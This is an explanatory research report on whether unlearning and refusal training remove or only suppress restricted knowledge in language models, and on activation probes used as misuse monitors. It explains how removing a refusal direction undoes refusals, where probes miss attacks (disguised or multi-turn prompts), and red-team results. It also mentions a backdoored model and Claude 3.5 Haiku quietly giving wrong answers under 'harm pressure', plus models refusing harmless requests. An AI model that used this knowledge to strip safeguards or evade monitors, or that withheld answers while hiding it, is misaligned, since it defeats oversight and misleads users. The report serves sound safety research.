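# Suppressing versus removing restricted concepts in language models

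## What it means to suppress or remove a concept in a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on trillions of words, mostly from the web, and it learns some things the developer would rather it did not pass on, such as private details about people, whole passages of copyrighted books, and methods for making a pathogen more dangerous. In this report, a restricted concept is any subject, fact or skill that the developer does not want the model to use or pass on. The developer can train the model not to express the concept, or can try to leave the model without the knowledge, and the model's outputs can look identical either way.

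*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, including Carmen Montenegro, a novelist who mostly writes historical fiction. Suppose a developer has taught a model this harmless fact and now wants it gone. A user asks four models what genre she writes in, and none of them answers correctly.

Asked about Montenegro, an invented author, one model replies that it does not know. Maini and colleagues trained models to do this, using a hundred variants of "I don't know". A second model produces gibberish. When Maini and colleagues asked one of their altered models about the career plans of a different invented author, the reply trailed off into "running running running". A third writes a fluent sentence saying that Montenegro writes romance. The fourth never saw her name in training, so its answer is a guess, which might well be romance too.

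All four models score zero on a test that counts correct answers, but only the untaught model is certain to lack the fact. The refusing model must still recognise her name to decline the right questions, and its training did not require it to lose the genre. The model that answers "romance" is the hardest to distinguish from the untaught model, because their replies may be identical even if the correct genre is still stored in its weights.

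Suppression means that the model does not express the knowledge, though its hidden states or weights still contain it. Removal means that the knowledge is absent, so the model's outputs and internal computations are like those of a model that never trained on it. Either can produce a low score on restricted questions.

### Where the knowledge could be

Telling suppression from removal requires a look inside the model, and for that a little machinery is enough. The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises that list. The list as it stands at a given token and layer is a hidden state (also called an activation or an internal representation). Each layer adds its output to what is already there:

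$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state that enters layer $\ell$ and $f_\ell$ is what the layer computes from it and from the hidden states of earlier tokens. The running total is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token.

The weights, or parameters, are the fixed numbers that determine what each layer computes. They stay the same across prompts, while hidden states are computed anew for each one. A fact can therefore be stored in the weights without being active, and it can also appear in the hidden states when a prompt evokes it, whether or not it reaches the output. The weights have no separate entry for Montenegro that someone could look up. As Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) stress in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, individual facts share parameters with other facts.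 Removing one therefore tends to damage others that use the same parameters.

Researchers commonly use directions and probes to study hidden states. A direction is a line in the space of hidden states along which some concept varies. If the hidden states for harmful prompts differ on average from those for harmless prompts, the line joining the two averages is a candidate for a "harmful" direction, and a hidden state's position along it is a single number. A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, that a researcher trains to predict a piece of information from hidden states. For example, to test whether a model still carries the answers to a set of four-choice questions, a researcher can train a probe to predict the right letter on half of the questions and try it on the other half. Success shows that the hidden states contain the information in readable form, but failure is weaker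 evidence that the information is absent, since a different probe might have found it.

In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and gains most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning is shorter, later training on chosen text that teaches the model to hold a conversation or to refuse. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. It is usually done through more fine-tuning. The developer supplies a forget set, which is text the model should lose, and often a retain set, which is text on which it should perform as well as before.

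### The retrained model as the standard

The untaught model supplies the strict standard for removal. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state it formally. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the forget set and $R = D \setminus F$ everything else. Training has random ingredients, such as the order of the documents, so the same data can yield many slightly different models. Write $\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$ for the distribution of models that training on $R$ alone produces, and $\mathcal{L}(\Theta')$ for the distribution that the unlearning procedure produces. Exact unlearning requires

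$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$$

and approximate unlearning requires only that some chosen distance between the two stays below a tolerance $\tau$. The distance can compare weights or behaviour. One popular version, borrowed from differential privacy, requires for every set $S$ of possible outcomes that

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta$$

and the same with $\Theta'$ and $\Theta_R$ swapped. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ close to zero, no test of any kind can tell with much confidence whether a model went through unlearning or never saw the data.

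The standard has some uncomfortable consequences. If a book review elsewhere in $R$ mentions Montenegro's historical novels, the retrained model will answer correctly, and so should the unlearned one. The standard also applies to skills. Yoon and colleagues describe a developer who trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission. Declining to repeat that company's solutions would not be enough, because the model must also lose any general improvement in mathematics that a model trained without them would lack.

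It is also hard to define what a restricted concept covers. Nobody has a list of the documents that taught a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and someone has to decide whether general virology counts. Yoon and colleagues call the removal of such concepts a policy-defined goal and prefer not to call it "unlearning". Even a perfect deletion of the hazardous documents might not achieve what the developer wants. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn that a model may rebuild a lost capability by recombining the harmless knowledge it kept. The nearest practical equivalent of a model that was never taught the concept is one whose developer deleted text on the subject before pretraining, which is called data filtering.

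*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does not use the retrained model as a direct reference, because retraining a large model only for comparison is usually impractical and outsiders rarely have the training data. It sets a weaker goal instead, that the model should no longer memorise the forget set and should preserve everything else. Yoon and colleagues reply that a definition does not change because it is expensive to check, and that researchers should name the best substitute they have, such as a smaller retraining study or a checkpoint from before the model saw $F$. Their argument is stronger. The most common definition of memorised text is text that some prompt can extract, and under that definition the model that says "romance" meets the weaker goal until somebody finds the right prompt.

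### Unlearning by output loss

The most direct way to attack the Montenegro fact is to train on it backwards. Ordinary training lowers the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

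This trains the model to make "historical fiction" as improbable as possible after the question, without specifying what it should answer instead. It also has no stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability can fall forever. The updates don't shrink even when the answer is already practically impossible, so the weights keep drifting from their starting values. As a result, the model loses all general ability and writes gibberish, which *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls catastrophic collapse.

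Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO keeps only the rejected half. With $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the model before unlearning and $\beta$ for a positive constant, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

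This pushes the model to find the answer much less likely than it used to, and then to leave it alone. The gradient shows how. It is the gradient-ascent gradient with each example multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal and $W = 1$, so NPO and gradient ascent take the same step. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that has fallen to a hundredth of its old probability has a $W$ of about 0.02 and barely changes the model. With $\beta = 0.1$, $W$ is still about 0.77 for that answer, and as $\beta$ goes to zero NPO approaches gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that the parameters' distance from their starting values grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

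Researchers usually add a second term that rewards good predictions on the retain set. A model trained with NPO and this term tends to write fluent sentences that have the right form but the wrong content, as the "romance" model does.

Both losses depend only on the probability of particular outputs, not on the model's hidden states. Any change to the weights that lowers this probability therefore satisfies them, including one that leaves the fact in the model and only stops the model from stating it. Even the output is only partly controlled, because probabilities sum to one and making one sentence less likely makes others more likely. Shankar and colleagues describe a "squeezing effect" in which the lost probability moves to paraphrases of the same answer.

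### Sorting methods by what they are for

*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) classifies unlearning methods by whether they are intended to erase knowledge or only to restrict the model's output, in which case the model may still encode the knowledge. Yoon and colleagues reserve "unlearning" for methods that aim to match a model retrained without the data to be forgotten, and sort the rest into five other intents. The table compares the two schemes. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) trains a model to produce a meaningless hidden state on hazardous text.

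| Method | What it changes | Ren and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, NPO | Weights, to make the true answer unlikely | Removal-intended | Output likelihood suppression |
| Training on "I don't know" | Weights, to make a refusal likely | Suppression-intended | Behavioural refusal |
| Training on substitute answers | Weights, to make another answer likely | Suppression-intended | Knowledge editing |
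| RMU | Weights, to disrupt hidden states | Suppression-intended | Internal representation obfuscation |
| Filters, altered prompts | Nothing inside the model | Suppression-intended | Inference-time intervention |

They disagree about gradient ascent and NPO. Ren and colleagues classify these as removal methods because they were meant to undo training by reversing it, though they do not think the methods achieve this. In one experiment they review, researchers compared a model's hidden states for three groups of invented authors: those it was meant to forget, those it was meant to keep, and some it had never encountered. After unlearning, the kept and unfamiliar authors were still close together, while the "forgotten" authors formed a separate cluster. If the model had lost its knowledge of the forgotten authors, it would have represented them like the unfamiliar ones. Including a question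 about a forgotten author in a prompt also worsened the model's answers to ordinary questions in the same prompt. On this reading, the model learns to respond to a forgotten author's name as if it knew nothing about them, so a method intended to remove knowledge ends up suppressing it.

A method's intended effect is therefore a poor guide to its actual effect, so Shankar and colleagues grade methods by their results. Behavioural suppression means that ordinary prompts no longer bring the knowledge out. Representation-level attenuation means that the knowledge leaves a weaker trace in the hidden states but can still be partly recovered. True forgetting means that the model is equivalent to the retrained model. They find no method that achieves true forgetting in any of the three families they review: gradient ascent and its variants, methods that estimate the influence of single training examples,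 and methods that update only selected parameters.

### What the benchmarks measure

Most results on unlearning come from three benchmarks, and they differ in how much they can reveal about removal.

TOFU is the set of 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for the field. Because the authors are fictitious, a researcher can fine-tune one copy of a model on all of them and another on only those it is to keep, which makes the untaught model cheap to build. The forget set covers 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. For each question about them, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio,

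$$R_{\mathrm{truth}} = \frac{\text{average probability of several false answers}}{\text{probability of a paraphrase of the true answer}}$$

with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. This catches a model that has stopped saying "historical fiction" but still finds it likelier than "romance". A statistical test then compares the spread of truth ratios in the unlearned model with the spread in the untaught one, and "forget quality" is the test's p-value. Above 0.05, the two models count as indistinguishable. That is a lenient rule, since failing to detect a difference is not the same as finding none, and the 1% forget set holds only 40 questions. Even so, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried got past 0.05 on it. Zhang and colleagues later found that on the 10% set only NPO with a retain term did so while keeping most of the model's general ability.

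TOFU is convenient, but the model learned about Montenegro in a brief fine-tuning run. Ren and colleagues point out that such knowledge is easier to separate from the model's other knowledge than anything learned in pretraining. Fine-tuned facts also tend to fade under any further training, so some of the apparent unlearning may be ordinary forgetting.

MUSE uses real text, the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, list six things that people might want from unlearning: no verbatim reproduction, no answers to questions about the text, no sign that the model ever trained on it, undamaged general ability, and the capacity to handle both large deletions and repeated ones. The third is the most telling for present purposes. A membership inference attack guesses whether a text was in the training data from how well the model predicts it. Lee and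 colleagues measure how well the attack separates the forget set from comparable text the model never saw, and compare the result with the same figure for a retrained model:

$$\mathrm{PrivLeak} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{unlearned}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{retrained}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{retrained}}}$$

AUC measures how well the attack tells the two apart, and 0.5 is chance. A model's leakage score can miss the target of zero in either direction. If the model still predicts the Harry Potter books suspiciously well, the unlearning was too weak. If it predicts them far worse than a model that had never seen them, the unlearning went too far, and the abnormal failure reveals that they were in the training data. Only one of eight methods avoided severe leakage of this kind, although most reduced verbatim copying and correct answers to some degree.

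WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the benchmark closest to the concerns of AI safety. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected four-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from specialists, at a cost of more than $200,000. The conference version has 3,668 questions. They cover knowledge that leads up to, lies next to or forms part of hazardous knowledge, but none states a dangerous recipe. To check that the proxy works, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

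A program scores WMDP by checking which of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, so a model that would refuse in conversation can still score well. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. That is reasonable for a model that never learned the material, but for a model trained to score low, it assumes that the training removed the knowledge, which is the point in dispute. A score well below the 25% expected from guessing would even be evidence against removal, because a model has to know the right answers to avoid them so reliably. WMDP also has no comparison model that never learned the material, because the knowledge came from pretraining, so Yoon and colleagues class it as a measure of suppression.

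A model that has lost all its knowledge also scores 25% on WMDP, so researchers pair WMDP with a general test, usually MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects from law to college biology. If the WMDP score falls to chance and the MMLU score barely changes, the damage was selective. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still reports both for Zephyr-7B, one of the models Li and colleagues used in 2024. But an average over 57 subjects can hide a large loss in a narrow area, and side effects are concentrated in topics close to the target. When Maini and colleagues made a model unlearn some invented authors, its answers about the other invented authors became much worse. Its answers about real authors deteriorated somewhat less, and its general world knowledge hardly changed.

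### Prompts or weights

How much the difference between suppression and removal matters depends on what outsiders can do with the model. Many people can only send it prompts, while the developer runs it, can screen inputs and outputs, and can fix leaks when they appear. Suppression may be enough under these conditions, and Ren and colleagues say the same of most commercial uses. It still has to withstand systematic searches for prompts that get around it.

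An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and change. Someone with a copy can switch off the filters, read or edit the hidden states, or fine-tune the model, and the developer cannot recall the copy. They can therefore recover knowledge that was only suppressed. A relearning test estimates how much effort this takes by briefly fine-tuning an unlearned model and measuring how fast the knowledge returns. Companies that sell fine-tuning as a service offer an intermediate level of access, because their customers can change the weights without seeing them.

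Removal does not make a model permanently safe either, because anyone with the weights and a collection of hazardous documents can teach it the subject from scratch. But the attacker has to find the documents and pay for the training, whereas suppression leaves most of that work already done. Shankar and colleagues consider behavioural suppression a sufficient defence for copyrighted text, since the danger is that the model recites it to a user, but they consider true forgetting the minimum for hazardous knowledge.

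## Refusal training: models that recognise restricted requests and decline

Refusal training is the most common way to suppress a restricted concept. The developer collects requests that the model should decline, pairs each with a refusal such as "I can't help with that", and fine-tunes the model until such replies become likely. The training set also needs harmless requests with helpful answers, including some requests that look dangerous. Without these, the model tends to refuse too often and may decline to tell a programmer how to kill a process on a server.

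Preference training works with comparisons. A person or another model reads two replies to the same prompt $x$ and picks the better one, $y^+$, over the worse one, $y^-$. For a restricted request $y^+$ is the refusal, and for a harmless request it is the helpful answer. Direct preference optimization, the method from which Zhang and colleagues derived NPO, then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

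where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this training. The loss falls as the model comes to favour $y^+$ over $y^-$ more strongly than it used to.

Like gradient ascent and NPO, both kinds of training act only on the probability of replies, so the knowledge can remain in the model. But they depend on the model distinguishing restricted requests from harmless ones. A question about how the 2017 Equifax breach happened shares much of its vocabulary with a request to break into a company's servers today, and the model has to answer the first and decline the second. It can do this only if its hidden states for the two requests differ in a way that later layers can use.

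Most of that difference seems to come from pretraining. *harmfulness directions in olmo* follows such directions through the training of OLMo, an open model, and finds that one major phase of their reorganisation happens fairly early in pretraining. Directions taken from late pretraining, before the model had learned to refuse anything, had a modest effect on the finished chat model, while directions taken after fine-tuning had a much larger one. Refusal training appears to strengthen and use a distinction the model had already learned from ordinary text, which is one reason recognition can suffer when a developer removes harmful text from pretraining.

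### Computing a refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for this distinction in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some of the models had learned to refuse from examples and others from preference training. The method, a difference of means, needs little more than averaging:

1. Run 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through the model, and record each one's hidden state at one layer and one token position.
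2. Average the hidden states within each group, which gives $\mu_{\mathrm{harmful}}$ and $\mu_{\mathrm{harmless}}$.
3. Subtract to get $r = \mu_{\mathrm{harmful}} - \mu_{\mathrm{harmless}}$, and divide by its length to get a direction $\hat r$ of length one.
4. Score any new prompt with hidden state $h$ by its position along that direction, $s = \hat r \cdot h$.

Hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the harmful prompts average (4, 3) and the harmless ones (1, −1). Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Projected onto this direction, the two averages score 4.8 and −0.2. A new prompt at (3, 2) scores 3.4, above the midpoint of 2.3, so it is closer to the harmful average along this direction. Researchers compute a candidate direction for each combination of layer and token position and keep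 the one that works best on further prompts.

A model may make no use of the information that a direction picks up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of a model with a planted backdoor, which behaves normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and dangerously when it gives 2024. A simple probe can detect the dangerous state without explaining how the model produces the behaviour. To find out whether a model uses a direction, a researcher has to change the hidden state and watch the output. One such change is to add a multiple of the direction:

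$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat r$$

Arditi and colleagues found that adding a single direction to a model's internal activations made the models they studied refuse harmless requests. Removing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, so people who hold a model's weights can undo its refusals.

The result held in all 13 models, and it suggested that refusal training had installed something close to a single control. Wang et al. (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that a refusal direction computed in one language also works in others. Other follow-up work complicates the single-control interpretation. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites a 2025 finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that cone-shaped families of directions can each control refusal.

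Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests with missing details and of harmless prompts that the model had misjudged. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any one of the directions to a model's hidden states made it refuse more prompts of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy, asked for the missing details or deflected. A single direction is therefore enough to increase or decrease refusal, but it doesn't adequately describe what the model represents when it refuses.

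### Harmfulness and refusal are separate

The difference of means is ambiguous because the harmful prompts in the comparison are mostly also the ones the model refuses. The direction could represent harm, the coming refusal or a mixture of both. To separate harm from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful instructions that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. They then checked whether the hidden states of these prompts lay closer to those of correctly refused prompts or correctly accepted ones.

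At the last token of the user's instruction, the hidden states for harmful instructions that the model accepted were close to those for other harmful instructions. A chat prompt then continues with a few formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. At the last of these, the hidden states for the same instructions were close to those for harmless instructions that the model accepted. At the first position, the hidden states reflected harmfulness, and at the second, whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the resulting harmfulness and refusal directions.

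Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse, so researchers needed a test in which the two would have different effects. They told a model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and instructed it to reply "Certainly" or "No". The model normally replied "No". It switched to "Certainly" when they added the harmfulness direction, but generally still replied "No" when they added the refusal direction.

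The unchanged "No" does not prove that the model's assessment of the cake stayed the same, because "No" can also express refusal. A reader of the work pointed out that a model that was really refusing would decline to answer the question at all. In reply, Zhao and colleagues accepted that the refusal direction may act shallowly, by bringing out words with a refusing meaning. The switch to "Certainly" is much harder to explain without a change in the model's assessment.

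The separation matters for jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. For some kinds of jailbreak, Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal dropped while the harmfulness signal stayed high. They used this to build a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a prompt using the model's hidden state at the end of the instruction rather than the model's reply. It correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion against Alibaba's Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text. The harmfulness signal also stayed largely unchanged in models retrained to accept harmful instructions. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, making it harder for a prompt to suppress one without the other.

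### Correct answers inside refusing models

A model might recognise that a request is harmful and still lack the facts to fulfil it. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested for this knowledge with the WMDP questions. They gave each question to two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, once in its usual four-choice form and several times without the options. Llama refused some of the open questions in most of its ten attempts, but both models refused at most a tiny share of the four-choice questions. In the four-choice form, the models answered the questions they had refused when open about as accurately as the rest, which showed that refusal training had left the knowledge in place.

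They also measured each prompt's cosine similarity to a refusal direction. In the eleventh layer of Llama, it averaged about 0.03 for benign prompts and 0.34 for a set of plainly harmful ones. It was 0.11 or 0.12 for open WMDP questions that Llama usually refused, but less than 0.04 for the same questions in four-choice form, almost as low as for the benign prompts. With the four-choice questions, Llama settled on an answer letter between layers 15 and 18, without the build-up towards a refusal that the open questions produced. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Disabling the ten heads that contribute most to the answer letter lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the probability of a word that typically opens a refusal from under 0.01 to 0.05. This recovery of refusal is small, and the effects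 were weaker still in Qwen, so the mechanism is best treated as a finding about one model.

The Llama result shows that a model can refuse a request even when it has the knowledge to answer. A short study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examines a model that gives wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly. The researchers wrote 129 questions with two options each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They call this effect harm pressure.

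To test whether the model still represented the correct answer, the researchers used features, which are directions in the hidden states that an automatic method finds and researchers label by the text that activates them. One feature responds to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Under harm pressure it was weaker overall, but in about 93% of cases it was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. The error arose in the attention heads that normally carry the correct option forward to the answer. Another feature is active when the model detects harm and offers an alternative, so the researchers named it "refuse and redirect". It interacted with features for harmful phrases and lowered the heads' attention to the correct option. Turning down this one feature raised accuracy to 93%.

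Other parts of the mechanism are less clear. Turning down the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer, although turning it up on the wrong option brought accuracy to 81%. The researchers ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The base model, which had only been pretrained, scored 100% with or without the harmful sentence, so the effect depends on later training, but the researchers don't know which part. The effect makes benchmark scores harder to interpret, because the model scored at chance on questions it could answer perfectly.

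### Probes as live monitors

If a model's hidden states indicate harm even when its reply does not, a developer can read them with a probe while the model is running. Having a second language model read every conversation is also accurate, but it can double the computation if the second model is comparable to the first. A probe needs far less because it reuses hidden states the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small external classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token.

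They work at Anthropic, and their probe looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At each token $t$ it computes a weighted sum of the hidden states from all layers, and averages the result over 16 tokens so that one odd word cannot trigger it. Call this average $\bar z_t$. The training labels cover whole exchanges, and that causes a difficulty: a harmful exchange may begin innocently, and it would be wrong to train the probe to see harm in the opening. The loss therefore gives each token the weight

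$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Tokens that already look harmless count for almost nothing, so the probe pays little penalty for passing over an innocent opening. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting makes a single confident false alarm expensive.

In the full system, the probe checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. A weighted sum of the two scores determines whether the exchange is blocked. Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 1, 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05%. This took roughly a fortieth of the computation needed to send everything to a single large classifier.

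Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack the system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one serious weakness, defined as a method that gets the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No method got answers to all eight at that standard. Attackers had found 13 serious weaknesses in the previous system in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four, so finding only one is encouraging but could partly be luck.

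Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini address cyberattacks, where harmful requests are much harder to distinguish from ordinary work. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest design, which averages the scores of all tokens, failed on long prompts because a harmful request attached to hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code barely changes the average. Their preferred probe computes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

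| Test prompts | Simple averaging probe | Ten-token window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions, wrongly flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Ordinary very long prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks, missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks within very long prompts, missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
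| Attacks spread over several turns, missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks that a model rewrote as stories, missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The window probe performs nearly as well as the language model overall and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. A combination that consulted the language model on the least certain 8% of prompts had a lower error rate than either alone, although the error bars are wide. Google has put probes based on this work into versions of Gemini that the public uses. However, the last row shows that the probe missed more than two-fifths of the attacks that another model had disguised. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

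Newer probes follow longer interactions. Alfano, Stein and colleagues described one for Beam, a large model from Reflection AI, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026). The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the conversation. They trained it on about a million labelled passages from sessions in which a model uses tools, with a separate label for each request or action. At a setting chosen to flag at most 5% of difficult but benign sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model reading the text. However, another language model supplied the labels, so these figures measure agreement with that model's application of the policy.

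At the same setting, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 benign coding sessions, about 18 of them. The text-reading models flagged three at most, though they scored whole sessions instead of checking every token. Running the probe on a separate, additional processor slowed Beam's text generation by 0.6%. Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had worked on Beam. With the probe, the share of all attempts that would have succeeded unnoticed fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had never faced the probe, so this is weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who could practise against it.

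OpenAI researchers have published a similar probe, and the tools are spreading beyond the large companies. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, offers an open-source library that runs probes inside serving software and can stop a reply before the next token. All of these monitors need upkeep because a probe fits the hidden states of one version of a model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that earlier work had not systematically checked whether a probe stays reliable when the developer updates the model.

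### The case for a model that recognises the subject

Monitors that probe a model's hidden states are also a reason to favour suppression over removal. They can detect harm only because the model represents it, and they might find little to detect in a model with no trace of the subject. The developer would then lose a warning that someone was trying to misuse the model, and the chance to intervene partway through a long task.

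Recognising restricted requests also helps honest users. Much restricted knowledge has legitimate uses, and in cybersecurity the same technique can be defence or attack depending on who asks and why. The policy behind Alfano and colleagues' training data always allows writing a patch, never allows stealing credentials, and allows or forbids scanning a network depending on its purpose. A model can apply such a rule only if it understands what a network scan is, and without that knowledge it could help neither attackers nor defenders. A model that represents its reason for declining can also state that reason or ask for the missing context, as the different refusal styles that Joad and colleagues catalogued suggest.

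Models don't always behave this well. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave wrong answers under harm pressure, often without any sign that it was withholding the right ones, so a legitimate user whose purpose it misread would have had no warning. Zhao and colleagues found models refusing requests that their hidden states represented as harmless. Better training might fix these failures to use recognition properly. Open-weight models remain the harder case, since anyone who runs a copy can leave the monitor out.

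## RMU and circuit breakers: disrupting hidden states on hazardous text

A change to a model's weights is present wherever the model is run, unlike a monitor. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published alongside WMDP in 2024, is the best-known attempt to remove hazardous knowledge this way. RMU targets a hidden state partway through the model, whereas gradient ascent and NPO target the answer's probability. On hazardous text, the model learns to produce a large, meaningless hidden state, which leaves the later layers with little usable information. On other text, it learns to keep the hidden state it already had.

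Li and colleagues designed RMU mainly for companies that run their own models. Such a company can let a customer fine-tune a model and then apply RMU just before deploying it. They also suggested RMU for open-weight releases, but conceded that it does not stop people from teaching the model the knowledge again.

### Two losses at one layer

The biology forget set consisted of the research papers that the WMDP questions were based on, and the cybersecurity set consisted of GitHub passages that a language model had rated as detailed instructions for attacks. The WMDP questions themselves were not used in training, because a useful method has to generalise from samples of a subject to the rest of it.

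RMU picks one layer and one random vector $u$ of length one, which stays fixed throughout. Write $h_t$ for the original model's hidden state at that layer for token $t$, and $h'_t$ for the hidden state of the model in training. The forget loss is the squared distance from a scaled-up copy of the random vector:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in \mathrm{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h'_t - c\,u\rVert^2\right]$$

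The retain loss is the squared distance from the original hidden state:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in \mathrm{retain}}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h'_t - h_t\rVert^2\right]$$

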